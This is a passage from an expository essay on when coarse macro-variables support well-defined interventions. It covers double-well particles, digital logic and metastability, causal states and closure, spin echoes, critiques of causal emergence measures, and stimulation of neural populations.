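| Release point x | Probability of settling on the right first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 (by definition) |

A particle released at 0.1 counts as "right" but has a 27 per cent chance of settling on the left. Anyone who can tolerate an error of one percentage point can treat all release points above about 0.4 as the same intervention. Positions near the barrier need to be given a third value, such as "undecided", or excluded from the permitted interventions.

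The measurement time also matters. After 0.01 units, the position still depends strongly on the release point. After 100 units, a particle released well inside the right-hand well is almost certainly still there. After several times 24,500 units, it is about equally likely to be on either side, so the effect of setting "right" is well defined but close to zero.

Some materials have many wells with barriers of very different heights. Shalizi and Moore discuss one example in *What Is a Macrostate?*: spin glasses, which are disordered magnets in which no arrangement of the atomic magnets satisfies all the forces between them. The time to leave a well grows exponentially with the height of its barrier. On a given timescale, the material practically never crosses the highest barriers, but it crosses the lowest ones so often that the wells on either side act as one. The discrete states of a spin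 glass therefore depend on how long someone observes it.

### Intervening on a continuous process

Placing the particle at 0.1 could mean holding it there or putting it there and letting go. The particle's equation is a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change with random influences. For systems of such equations, Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, define a perfect intervention as replacing a variable's whole path over time with a chosen path while leaving the equations for the other variables unchanged.

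An artificial circuit of three genes in a bacterium illustrates this. The first gene represses the second, the second represses the third, and the third represses the first, so their activity rises and falls in turn. Knocking out the first gene means holding its messenger molecules at zero for the entire period. The second gene, no longer repressed, then becomes highly active and represses the third.

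A perfect intervention that held the particle at 0.1 throughout would prevent it from settling. Starting the particle at 0.1 and then releasing it fixes its path only until the release. Boeken and Mooij allow for such cases by dividing time into intervals and treating the path over each interval as a separate variable. An intervention can then set the first part of the path and let the original equation determine the rest.

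Setting the particle to "right" is even less specific, because many paths end on the right. But after the release, the particle's motion depends only on its release point and the later kicks. Paths that end at the same release point therefore have the same effect on what follows, and the committor is enough to compare the different ways of setting the particle to "right".

Merging values is riskier than leaving out variables. Boeken and Mooij show that, under suitable conditions, a modeller can remove a variable by substituting its solution into the other equations, and that intervening on the remaining variables gives the same result before or after the removal. There is no such guarantee in general when a modeller merges values, for example by replacing the position x with "left" or "right".

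They also warn that the mathematics permits interventions that nobody could carry out. For example, fixing both the inflow and outflow of atoms in the gene circuit could violate conservation of atoms.

An intervention can change a system's equation of motion instead of its state. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model of a growing tumour. At time 10, a treatment removes 60 per cent of the tumour and returns it to its original size. The tumour then follows its original growth curve ten time units late and approaches the same final size. The treatment's effect shrinks towards zero over time, so a study's result depends on when the tumour is measured. A treatment that changed the growth parameters could change the final size.

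In the double well, tilting the potential would change the dynamics, whereas pushing the particle over the barrier changes only its state. When a system has a single stable state, like the tumour's final size, the effect of a push fades as the system returns to that state. The double well has two stable states, so a brief push can have an effect that lasts about 24,500 units of time. Steele and colleagues would still call this effect transient, but it is practically permanent for somebody who watches for 100 units. A memory device relies on brief pushes having such long-lasting effects.

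### Digital voltages

Engineers build digital circuits so that all voltages within a wide range have the same effect. In TTL, a long-established family of 5-volt chips, a gate must treat any input up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input of at least 2 volts as a 1. The voltages in between form a forbidden band, where the manufacturer does not guarantee the gate's behavior. Outputs must meet stricter limits of at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. A signal can therefore pick up to 0.4 volts of noise between gates and still count as the same symbol.

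Each gate also restores the signal. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces at least 2.4 volts whether its input is 0.1 or 0.7 volts. A second inverter then delivers a clean 0 in both cases. Differences between versions of "0" therefore shrink at each stage, whereas differences in the doubling map double. As a result, a signal can pass through millions of gates without accumulating errors, unlike a signal in a chain of analogue amplifiers that each add a small error.

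The forbidden band is a testable restriction on the permitted interventions because the manufacturer specifies its voltages in advance. Signals must cross the band whenever they change, so in most designs a clock delays each reading until the signal has had time to settle.

The scheme can fail when an outside signal, such as a key press, is not synchronized with the clock. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, typically with two inverters in a loop, so that each keeps the other's input steady. Like the double well, it has two stable states with an unstable balance point between them. If the incoming signal changes just as the flip-flop reads it, the flip-flop can start very close to the balance point, a condition engineers call metastability. One gate may then read the intermediate voltage as 0 while another reads it as 1, in which case no single value of the bit explains what the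 circuit does next.

A flip-flop's displacement from its balance point grows by a factor of e in each period T. Growing from a millivolt to a volt takes about 7T, and from a microvolt about 14T. No waiting time is certain to be long enough, because the displacement can start arbitrarily small. But the probability that the flip-flop has not settled to 0 or 1 falls by a factor of e with each further T. Designers therefore usually add a second flip-flop that reads the first one a clock cycle later. If T is 20 picoseconds and the wait is one nanosecond, this reduces the probability by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The bit is still an approximation, but very few other coarse variables are as reliable.

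### Finding states from observations

For the particle and the flip-flop, someone already knows the equations or has designed the circuit. Researchers who have only measurements need a way to find suitable states. Shalizi and Moore propose a method that also addresses an old question in physics about whether macrostates belong to the world or only reflect what people can measure. They reject the view that macrostates are purely subjective, since an ice cube melts whether or not anyone keeps track of its molecules.

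The method starts from what an observer can measure, which divides the microstates into cells. The observer records a long series of measurements, then groups together past series, or histories, that give every possible future series the same probability. These groups are called causal states, and they always form a Markov chain. No coarser grouping predicts the measurements as well.

On this account, macrostates are the cells of the coarsest refinement of the original partition that has Markov dynamics. The observer's instruments determine the original partition, and the dynamics determines how much it must be refined. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, a partition by pressure, volume and temperature needs no refinement. For a magnet, a partition by applied field alone does, because the magnet's response also depends on earlier fields. Measuring the magnetisation as well removes the need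 to know this history.

Measurements can also be too fine or too infrequent. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals look the same when turned end over end, so an instrument that distinguished one end from the other would record a meaningless difference. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, no reading helps to predict the next one, and the causal states reduce to one.

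Good macrostates can also be more efficient for prediction than the microstate. Shalizi and Moore estimate that specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 per cent) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the microstate even a nanosecond later.

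Despite their name, causal states are based on prediction, so they resemble the observational classes of causal feature learning more than its causal classes. In the doubling map, for example, the symbols behave like independent coin tosses, which already form a Markov chain, so the search for a refinement stops immediately. Yet setting a symbol is ambiguous, because points that share the symbol can lead to different later symbols. The particle in the double well, checked every 10 units of time, also gives a two-valued sequence that is very nearly a Markov chain, but there nearly every version of "right" has the same effect. This difference can't be detected from the sequences alone, only by examining the underlying continuous states.

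### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues make this comparison between levels explicit. They use the analogy of software. When a computer carries out the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b and not on the details of the transistors. They ask when a natural system has a macro-variable that is independent of its microstates in the same way, and they define three forms of independence, or closure:

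- **Informational closure:** the history of the microstates adds nothing to what the macro-variable's own history reveals about its future.
- **Causal closure:** grouping macro-level histories by what they predict about the macro-variable gives the same distinctions as grouping micro-level histories by what they predict about it.
- **Computational closure:** merging the causal states of the detailed process gives the causal states of the macro-variable, so a modeller can obtain the coarse model by simplifying the detailed one.

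The first two are equivalent. For a macro-variable computed from the present microstate, they also imply the third, but the third does not imply them. The doubling map is again the counterexample. Its symbols have only one causal state because, like coin flips, they are independent of one another. Merging all the causal states of the detailed process gives that one state, so the symbols are computationally closed. They are not informationally closed, because the quarter containing x determines the next symbol, while the past symbols give no information about it.

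A process's causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the detailed process has a long memory. Rosas and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, strongly lumpable groupings of these states correspond to informational and causal closure. Weakly lumpable groupings guarantee only computational closure, which can fail if the system leaves its usual distribution. We can therefore use existing algorithms for finding lumpable partitions to search for closed macro-variables.

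One system can have several closed levels. Suppose a walker moves at random around a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. All links within communities are equally strong, and all links between communities are equally weak. The present community is enough to predict the next one, whichever node the walker is on. The size of the present community is also enough to predict the size of the next. Each level passes the same strict test, so no single level of description is the correct one.

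Causal closure concerns histories, so it does not always make an intervention at a single moment well defined. Rosas and colleagues describe a process that cycles through four microstates, with the first two merged into one macrostate and the last two into another, like a traffic light that is green for two minutes and then red for two minutes. From the light's recent history, an observer can tell whether it is in its first or second minute of green and can predict the next colour perfectly, so the colour is causally closed. But an engineer who switches the light to green can set its timer to either minute, and the light will stay green at the next step if the timer is set to the first minute but turn red if it is set to the second. Strong lumpability would rule this out because it requires all microstates of the same colour to have the same effect on the next colour.

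Rosas and colleagues caution that closure supports claims about the effects of interventions only if the micro-level description is fully observed, or at least if its conditional probabilities stay the same under intervention. Otherwise, closure shows only that the macro-variable is the best available predictor. Suppose a weather log contains hourly barometer readings and many other measurements, none of which improves the forecast of the next barometer reading. The barometer reading is then informationally closed relative to the log. But if someone turns the needle to "high" by hand, it springs back, because its position depends on the air pressure, which is missing from the log.

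Even with complete data, closure can be nearly perfect while some versions of an intervention remain ambiguous. The theory of Rosas and colleagues covers discrete processes whose statistics don't change over time, so applying it to the double well means dividing x into small intervals and sampling at regular times. If the observer samples every 10 time units, knowing the particle's current side leaves less than a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty about its next side. Knowing x exactly can't remove more than that, so "left" and "right" are almost closed by this measure. But the measure weights each microstate by how often it occurs, and an undisturbed particle spends only about 0.01 per cent of its time between −0.3 and 0.3. If an experimenter releases the particle at 0.1, in one of these rare states, a prediction based only on its being on the right will be badly wrong.

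## Averaging over the microstates behind a macrostate

If we know only which side of a double well a particle is on, we can still make predictions that are accurate on average, provided that particles start from each position in the same proportions as an undisturbed particle visits it. More generally, any coarse intervention has a single average result once the probabilities of its versions are fixed, as with the cheap insurance plans. That result holds only while the probabilities stay the same, so it matters where they come from.

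### Heating a gas

Suppose a flame heats one rigid, sealed one-litre flask of air from below, and an electric wire heats another from the middle. If both add the same amount of energy, the flasks soon reach the same pressure, although the two methods leave the molecules in very different arrangements at first.

This happens because almost all microstates with the same energy, volume and number of molecules look alike on a large scale, and collisions soon carry the gas from an unusual microstate to a typical one. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the flask, the probability that the fraction in the left half differs from one half by more than a billionth is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Averaging over microstates is safe here because any distribution that doesn't favour the rare exceptions gives practically the same pressure.

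The outcome and the time of measurement still matter. Pressure differences even out in a fraction of a second, while temperature differences can last a minute or more. The gauges can show the same pressure before the temperatures are equal, because the pressure of a gas like air depends almost entirely on its energy per unit volume, and hardly at all on how that energy is distributed between warm and cool regions.

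Collisions also can't erase every difference between versions. Heating air from 300 to 330 kelvin in a rigid flask raises its pressure by 10 per cent. Warming it by the same amount through compression in an insulated cylinder raises its pressure by about 40 per cent. The compressed air stays at the higher pressure because collisions don't change the volume. Temperature therefore has a well-defined effect on pressure only if the volume and the amount of gas are also specified.

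In principle, some microstates behave very differently from the average even when energy, volume and amount are all fixed. Suppose a gas expands from one half of a box to fill the whole, and someone then exactly reverses the velocity of every molecule. The gas would look like any other gas at that temperature and density, but it would retrace its path and gather in one half of the box again. Nobody can reverse the molecules in a flask of air this precisely.

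### The spin echo

In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) achieved a partial reversal of this kind with atomic nuclei. Hydrogen nuclei in a liquid such as glycerine behave like tiny spinning magnets. In a strong magnetic field, slightly more of them point along the field than against it, which gives the liquid a net magnetisation. A short radio pulse can tip this magnetisation sideways. It then rotates around the field's direction and produces a signal in a nearby coil.

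The signal soon dies away because the field is slightly stronger in some places than in others. Some nuclei therefore rotate faster than others, so their directions spread out and their contributions cancel. Hahn applied a second, identical pulse at a time τ after the first, and the signal came back at time 2τ with no further pulse. In photographs of the effect in glycerine, the two pulses are half a millisecond apart.

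To see why, take the average rate of rotation as a reference, and consider a group of nuclei that rotate faster than this by an amount δ. By the time of the second pulse, the group has turned through an extra angle δτ. The pulse tips one part of the group's sideways magnetisation out of the plane of rotation and leaves the other part, which is proportional to sin(δτ). If the group started with magnetisation M, its contribution to the signal at a later time t is

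M sin(δτ) sin(δ(t − τ)) = ½M [cos(δ(t − 2τ)) − cos(δt)]

At most times, the cosines for different groups cancel. But at t = 2τ, the first cosine is 1 for every group, whatever its δ, so the contributions add up. In this idealised case, the echo reaches half the strength of the original signal.

Hahn's sample just before the second pulse has zero net magnetisation, and so does a sample just placed in the magnet, whose nuclei still point in random directions. The same pulse produces an echo in Hahn's sample and no signal in the other. Setting the magnetisation to zero is therefore an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the response to a later pulse.

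The missing variable is the magnetisation of each group of nuclei that rotate at the same rate. In Hahn's sample, every group is still magnetised but the groups point in different directions, while in the new sample no group is magnetised. Recording the magnetisation of each group restores consistency, because each group's response depends only on its own magnetisation, its rate of rotation and the pulses. If every sample has been through the same first pulse, the time since that pulse is the only extra number needed.

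The hidden order fades because neighbouring nuclei disturb each other's rotation, nuclei lose energy to their surroundings, and molecules drift to places where the field is different. Hahn measured how quickly the first two processes happen from how the echo shrank, correcting for the drift. Once these processes have destroyed the order, it is accurate to treat the sideways directions of the nuclei as random.

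Researchers often choose the probabilities of the microstates by a general rule instead of studying how the system reached its present state. A maximum-entropy intervention sets the macro-variable and otherwise spreads the probability over the microstates as evenly as possible. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, defends this as an unbiased probe because it adds no arbitrary correlations at the micro level. For zero magnetisation, the rule describes the new sample correctly. It fails for Hahn's sample because the first pulse and the uneven field have correlated each nucleus's direction with its rate of rotation.

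### Effective information

The best-known use of maximum-entropy interventions is in the theory of causal emergence, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. According to this theory, a coarse description of a system can contain more information about causes and effects than a complete detailed description.

The theory originally measured this by effective information. To calculate it for a system with n states, one sets the system to each state with probability 1/n and sees which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the two states, which is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. It can be written as

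EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state that was set)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if the system can reach many different states, and the second is small if each intervention has a predictable result. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the example of a light switch, which has an effective information of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings that produce 256 distinct levels of brightness has 8 bits.

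Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence is a Markov chain with eight states. From any of the first seven, the chain moves to one of those seven at random, each with probability 1/7. The eighth state always leads back to itself. If an experimenter sets all eight states equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so their entropy is 3 bits. The remaining uncertainty is log₂7 ≈ 2.81 bits after each of the first seven states and zero after the eighth. Therefore

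EI = 3 − 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits

In the coarse description, the first seven states form macrostate A and the eighth is macrostate B. Each macrostate always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, nearly twice the value for the eight-state description.

This coarse-graining is strongly lumpable, since all seven microstates in A are certain to lead to A. Setting A has a well-defined effect on the next macrostate, so the gain doesn't come from averaging over versions that disagree. It comes from a change in how often the experimenter sets state 8. Under the first calculation, this happens one time in eight, and under the second, one time in two. The effect of this change is easy to see if we calculate the mutual information for both descriptions with both sets of probabilities:

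| Probabilities of the interventions | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for every state | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 for state 8, 1/14 for each other state | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions always give the same number of bits when the probabilities are the same. The gain in the theory comes from comparing 0.54 bits in the first row with 1 bit in the second.

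Coarse-graining alone can't increase the mutual information in any system. Macrostates are computed from microstates, so if the probabilities are the same at both levels, the macrostates can't contain information that the microstates lack, and they often contain less. In a variant of the chain that Hoel describes, the first seven states still lead only to one another but with unequal probabilities. The detailed description has 0.81 bits, of which about 0.26 concern which of the seven states comes next. The coarse description discards those 0.26 bits, but its effective information is still 1 bit because of the new weights.

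Hoel attributes causal emergence to this reweighting and compares it to sending messages through a noisy channel. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry under any choice of input probabilities. A sender approaches this limit by avoiding signals that the receiver would confuse. Likewise, an experimenter who moves to a coarse description intervenes less often on states whose effects are hard to tell apart. Hoel obtains the same gain without merging any states. In a chain where six states lead to any of the eight at random and two always stay as they are, effective information is 0.63 bits if the experimenter sets all eight states equally often and 1 bit if the experimenter sets only the two stable ones.

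The comparison with a channel is sound, but it makes the detailed description's score depend on how finely someone divides the noisy states. If A contained 999 interchangeable microstates instead of seven, the detailed description would score about 0.01 bits and the coarse one would still score 1 bit, even though an experimenter could control exactly as much as before.

### What an average can conceal

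Hoel defines an intervention on a macrostate as an equal mixture of the interventions on its microstates. In the eight-state chain, this choice is harmless because those interventions all have the same effect. But the definition assigns the macrostate a single effect even when their effects differ.

Suppose we change one row of the chain, so that state 7 leads to state 8 half the time and otherwise to one of the first seven states at random. Setting A now has an ambiguous effect, because the probability that the chain moves to B on the next step is 0.5 if the experimenter uses state 7 and 0 for any other state in A. Averaging equally over the seven states gives 1/14, or about 0.07, which is wrong for each of them.

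There is still a coarse description without any ambiguity, which merges only states 1 to 6. All six have the same chance, 1/7, of moving to state 7. But it has a lower effective information than the ambiguous description:

| Description | Effective information | Do all versions of each intervention agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate states | 0.57 bits | Yes (only one version each) |
| States 1–6 merged | 0.67 bits | Yes |
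| States 1–7 merged | 0.81 bits | No |

A search for the highest effective information would therefore select the description that hides an ambiguity. Frederick Eberhardt, one of the developers of causal feature learning, and Lin Lin Lee criticised the theory along these lines in 2022. Liu and Zhang explain that the original theory selects the coarse-graining with the highest effective information, regardless of how far the coarse model's predictions depart from the system's real behaviour. They call this departure the closure defect. In the altered chain, the closure defect for a system that starts in state 7 is 0.43, because the true probability is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 0.07.

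Another objection concerns the word "emergence". In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson took Hoel and colleagues to be claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the theory supports only a weaker conclusion. Anyone who sets a macrostate also sets a microstate, so the macro-intervention can't have causal power that the corresponding micro-intervention lacks. When effective information rises, only the description has changed. Dewhurst still thinks the measure is useful for finding what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that support efficient predictions. Whether a pattern is efficient in this sense is objective, even though the gain is in explanation rather than causal power.

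The tie between the two descriptions of the eight-state chain supports Dewhurst's conclusion. Hoel also accepts that the detailed description determines every coarse one, so much of the disagreement is about what to call the gain. The hidden ambiguity is a more practical problem because it can lead someone to expect the wrong result from an intervention.

### Other measures of causation

One reply to the critics is that causal emergence does not depend on effective information. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The measures behave similarly because they are built from sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause,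 and its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent.

For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength by how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, compared with the alternatives. In the original eight-state chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7. If the experimenter instead picks one of the other seven states at random, the probability of reaching state 2 is 6/49, so the difference is only 1/49. At the coarse level, A leads to A with probability 1 and B never leads to A, so the difference is 1.

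This increase has two sources. First, the effect now includes any of the seven states in A instead of just one. This change alone raises the difference to 1/7, with state 1 still as the cause. Second, the alternatives to the cause have changed. The detailed calculation compares state 1 mostly with other members of A, while the coarse one compares A only with B.

Comolatti and Hoel therefore show that the result also holds for measures other than effective information. But agreement among measures doesn't resolve the concealed ambiguity, because one can apply each measure to a coarse model after averaging over the microstates. In the altered chain, Eells's measure gives B a strength of 0.93 as a cause of B, with A as the alternative. The strength would be 0.5 if the experimenter always used state 7 to set A, and 1 if they always used one of the other six states.

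### The choice of a maximum-entropy intervention

Hoel and other supporters of the theory defend uniform probabilities by comparing them to a randomised trial. If an experimenter sets every state equally often, the results depend only on the mechanism, not on how often each state occurs naturally. Uniform probabilities also make a system's inputs independent of each other. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* uses this independence to separate the information each input provides alone from the information only a combination provides. For instance, if an output is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ, each input alone provides 0 bits and the two together provide 1 bit. Observational data might obscure this because the inputs could be correlated.

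However, the rule does not determine which states should be equally likely. In the eight-state chain, it gives state 8 a probability of 1/8 if applied to the microstates and 1/2 if applied to the macrostates. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, argue that each level needs its own uniform distribution. To find out what a light switch does, one compares "up" with "down", without counting the atoms in the switch. This is a good reason to give the two positions equal probabilities when asking what the switch does, but a weaker reason to conclude that one level has more causal power than another, since the two levels' scores come from different experiments.

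A maximum-entropy intervention can also produce microstates that rarely occur naturally. Chen applied such interventions to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Each intervention set the average of a square block of magnets, and Chen measured how much information that value gave about the block's average one time step later. On a 64 × 64 grid, the information rose from 0.03 bits for single magnets to 1.46 bits for 16 × 16 blocks, then fell to 1.08 bits for 32 × 32 blocks.

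Chen's explanation is that averaging over a larger block removes more noise, but a very large block can't respond as a whole in a single step. The main derivation shows only that a lower bound on effective information has a peak, so it does not quite establish that effective information itself must have one. The evidence from Chen's second simulation, in which agents influence one another by leaving trails, is also weak. The highest value was 0.86 bits, compared with about 0.75 for the next smaller and larger blocks, and the standard errors were about 0.05.

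Even where the peak is clear, it applies to blocks prepared as in Chen's intervention, which sets the magnets within a block independently. Suppose three-quarters of the magnets in a block point up. If the rest are scattered, most will soon flip because their neighbours point up, but if they form a solid patch, most will stay down because their neighbours do too. The block's average is the same in both cases, but its next value is likely to differ. Near the temperature Chen used, neighbouring magnets naturally form patches, so an average over independently set magnets can be a poor guide to how a block behaves when it has developed undisturbed.

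### A dimmer and a switch

The probabilities can instead reflect what somebody is able to do. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, develop this idea for continuous systems, where effective information would be infinite if people could set and measure everything with perfect precision. Their example is a dimmer that controls a lamp. The user can set the dimmer anywhere between 0 and 1, with a typical error δ, and the resulting brightness has a typical error ε. If brightness rises in proportion to the setting and both errors are small,

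EI ≈ −½ log₂[2πe(ε² + δ²)]

where e ≈ 2.718. With both errors at 0.03, this is about 2.5 bits, so the dimmer gives the user roughly as much control as a perfectly reliable device with five or six settings.

Chvykov and Hoel compare a dimmer with a switch that uses only the dimmer's two end positions. The switch can have at most 1 bit of effective information. When errors are small, the dimmer has more because the user can produce many distinguishable levels of brightness. As errors grow, the intermediate settings become hard to tell apart, and eventually the switch has more effective information.

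As in the eight-state chain, the gain comes from the probabilities assigned to the settings. An imprecise dimmer scores lower than a switch only because the calculation gives equal weight to all the dimmer's settings, including the useless ones. The dimmer's owner can always use just the two ends, so replacing it with a switch adds no control.

But the example also suggests a better way to choose a description. Chvykov and Hoel ask which model best matches the interventions available to a particular user. A two-state model of the dimmer leaves out little that someone with an unsteady hand can control, but a lot that a precise machine can. We can test the choice of model because we can measure the user's errors independently of it. The two-state model also doesn't hide an average, because each of its interventions aims at a single setting. The small errors around that setting come from the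 user and the lamp, not from a rule for mixing different interventions.

### Revisions of the theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with a score equal to determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism measures how predictable the effects of each state are, and specificity measures how little the effects of different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. The score equals the effective information divided by log₂n, the number of bits needed to identify one of the n states.

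The division changes which systems count as emergent. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to a state in its own block. Effective information is 1 bit for both descriptions, so the system is not emergent under the original theory. Equal probabilities for the eight states also make the two blocks equally likely, so grouping the states does not change the weighting. The new score still rises from 1/3 to 1, because the same 1 bit is divided by 3 at the detailed level and by 1 at the coarse level.

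Hoel correctly says that the new theory no longer needs uniform probabilities to detect emergence. In the original eight-state chain, if state 8 has a probability of 1/8 at both levels, the score still rises from 0.18 to 0.54. But the gain now comes from using fewer states to convey the same information. The score is best understood as measuring how efficiently a description captures a system's causal structure, which fits Dewhurst's interpretation.

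A second change, which bears directly on ambiguous interventions, is that Hoel discards any coarse description that is inconsistent with the detailed one. The test starts the system in every possible microstate and compares the two descriptions' predictions over the next five steps. In the altered chain, this would eliminate the description that merges states 1 to 7, because its prediction is wrong for state 7. The description that merges only states 1 to 6 would pass. Its score is 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the eight separate states, so there would still be emergence according to the theory, and the merging would not conceal an ambiguity. Merging all the states into one would also pass, as it does in any system, so Hoel also requires the score to increase.

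Jansma and Hoel then extended the theory to every possible way of grouping a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. A grouping belongs to what they call the system's emergent hierarchy if it scores higher than all the finer groupings from which it could be formed. In a six-state example, the detailed description scores 0.63. Merging the states one way lowers the score to 0.13, while merging them into suitable pairs raises it to 0.84.

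However, Jansma and Hoel dropped the consistency test, reporting, without showing the data, that it had made no significant difference to their results. It would make a difference in the altered chain. If the microstates in each group have equal weight, merging states 1 to 7 gives a score of 0.81, higher than any finer grouping can reach, so without the test this description would join the hierarchy despite its ambiguity. Jansma and Hoel state that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to the revised theory, which is reasonable for the criticism of uniform probabilities, but the objection about concealed ambiguity applies again without the consistency test.

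Liu and Zhang's framework of November 2026 reintroduces the test in a more flexible form. An emergent coarse description must satisfy the researcher's conditions for an acceptable coarse-graining, do more than rename the detailed states, and improve on the detailed description in some chosen respect, such as effective information. The researcher can include a small closure defect among the conditions, with a tolerance set in advance, but it never counts as an improvement in itself. For the altered chain, a researcher who required the coarse model's probabilities to be right to within 0.05 for every starting state would have to reject the merger of states 1 to 7, however high its score.

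## Discrete states and continuous activity in the brain

Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons while an animal makes a decision. They usually condense such recordings into a few population variables, many of which are weighted sums of the neurons' activity:

m = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and uᵢ is a fixed weight. Suppose a mouse has to lick left or right. Then m predicts the direction of the lick if neurons that fire more before right licks have positive weights and those that fire more before left licks have negative ones. Many patterns of firing give the same m, just as two different mixes of HDL and LDL can give Medium cholesterol. Setting m has a well-defined effect on the lick only if all patterns with the same m give the same probability of licking right.

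### Surfaces, attractors and rhythms

The activity of n neurons is a point in n-dimensional space. Connected neurons tend to become more or less active together, so the point normally stays close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a neural manifold. A position on this surface coarsely describes the activity of the whole population.

Directions in this space differ in what they affect. *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025), a review, separates potent dimensions of motor cortex, which drive the muscles, from null dimensions, which support preparation without causing movement. Suppose two neurons excite a muscle equally. The force depends on the sum of their firing rates, so it stays the same if one rate rises and the other falls by the same amount. The sum has a well-defined effect on the present force. But if the difference between the rates helps prepare the next movement, two pairs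 of rates with the same sum can lead to different movements a moment later.

Some population variables are also stable over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which activity returns after a small disturbance. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes attractor models as singularly successful in explaining how the brain keeps information in working memory, corrects errors and adds up noisy cues, even though a single neuron's response to an input fades quickly. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares activity in a network with two discrete attractors to a ball that falls into one of two valleys. In a continuous attractor, the ball is on flat ground and stays wherever it is put. A line attractor is flat in only one direction, like a level gutter, so a ball pushed up the side rolls back but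 one pushed along the gutter stays in its new place.

Rhythms need a different summary. Their strength and frequency can stay constant while the activity of every neuron keeps changing.

### What a stimulation experiment sets

Experimenters can't directly change a population variable. An electrode excites whatever cells are near its tip. Optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, lets experimenters choose the cells, and the most precise lasers can target them one by one. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie et al., 2025) points out that even these methods act on subsets of neurons, not on dimensions of population activity.

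The difference can be large. Suppose a population variable gives each of 100 neurons a weight of 0.1. To raise it by 10, an experimenter can make every neuron fire one more spike per second, or make five of them fire 20 more. The first change moves the population's activity 10 units, all along the chosen dimension. The second moves it about 45 units, which by Pythagoras' theorem consists of the same 10 units along that dimension and about 44 at right angles to it.

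A push along the usual surface, or manifold, takes the population to a state it might have reached by itself, so recordings of undisturbed activity show what tends to follow. A push off the manifold can produce a pattern that has never occurred. The circuit may cancel this pattern or turn it into a large change of another kind, and past recordings may contain no examples of either response. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (2021) describes stimulation within the manifold as an emerging challenge because it requires the right pattern across many neurons and over time.

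Keeping activity on the surface may not be enough, since activity normally moves across it in particular directions. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (2026) therefore proposes distinguishing "on-dynamics" from "off-dynamics" perturbations, and suggests that artificially induced spikes are typically off-dynamics. The timing of stimulation also matters, because the same injected pattern can have different effects in different network states, as *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) notes. In that paper's proof-of-principle experiment, the current activity of a mouse's cortex guided the stimulation while the mouse judged whether a texture was rough or smooth.

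One way to restrict the permitted interventions is to limit a causal claim to pushes that move neural activity along the surface it usually occupies. This restriction is testable if researchers measure the surface before they stimulate.

### Two choices in frontal cortex

The best-studied case of discrete attractors in the mouse comes from a task with a short delay. A tone indicates whether the mouse should lick left or right, but the mouse has to wait for a second signal before licking. During the wait, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area, moves towards one of two end points, one for each direction.

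Inagaki and colleagues, whose work the Simons Foundation article describes, disturbed this activity with light. The activity usually returned to the end point it had been approaching, but occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. In a continuous attractor, the activity would have stayed wherever the disturbance left it. The team also injected current into single cells and found no slowing of their internal dynamics during the delay, and so no sign that the persistence came from inside the cells.

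Activity reached the same end point with and without a disturbance, and the lick tended to match that end point in both cases. This partly compares versions, but only at the end of the process, after the network has settled.

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues studied what happens earlier, using a simulated network fitted to recordings of 7,884 neurons from this area. They defined three coding dimensions, for the tone, the choice and the response, which together explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the recordings. To reproduce the recordings well, the network also needed about seven residual dimensions, along which activity differs little between left and right trials.

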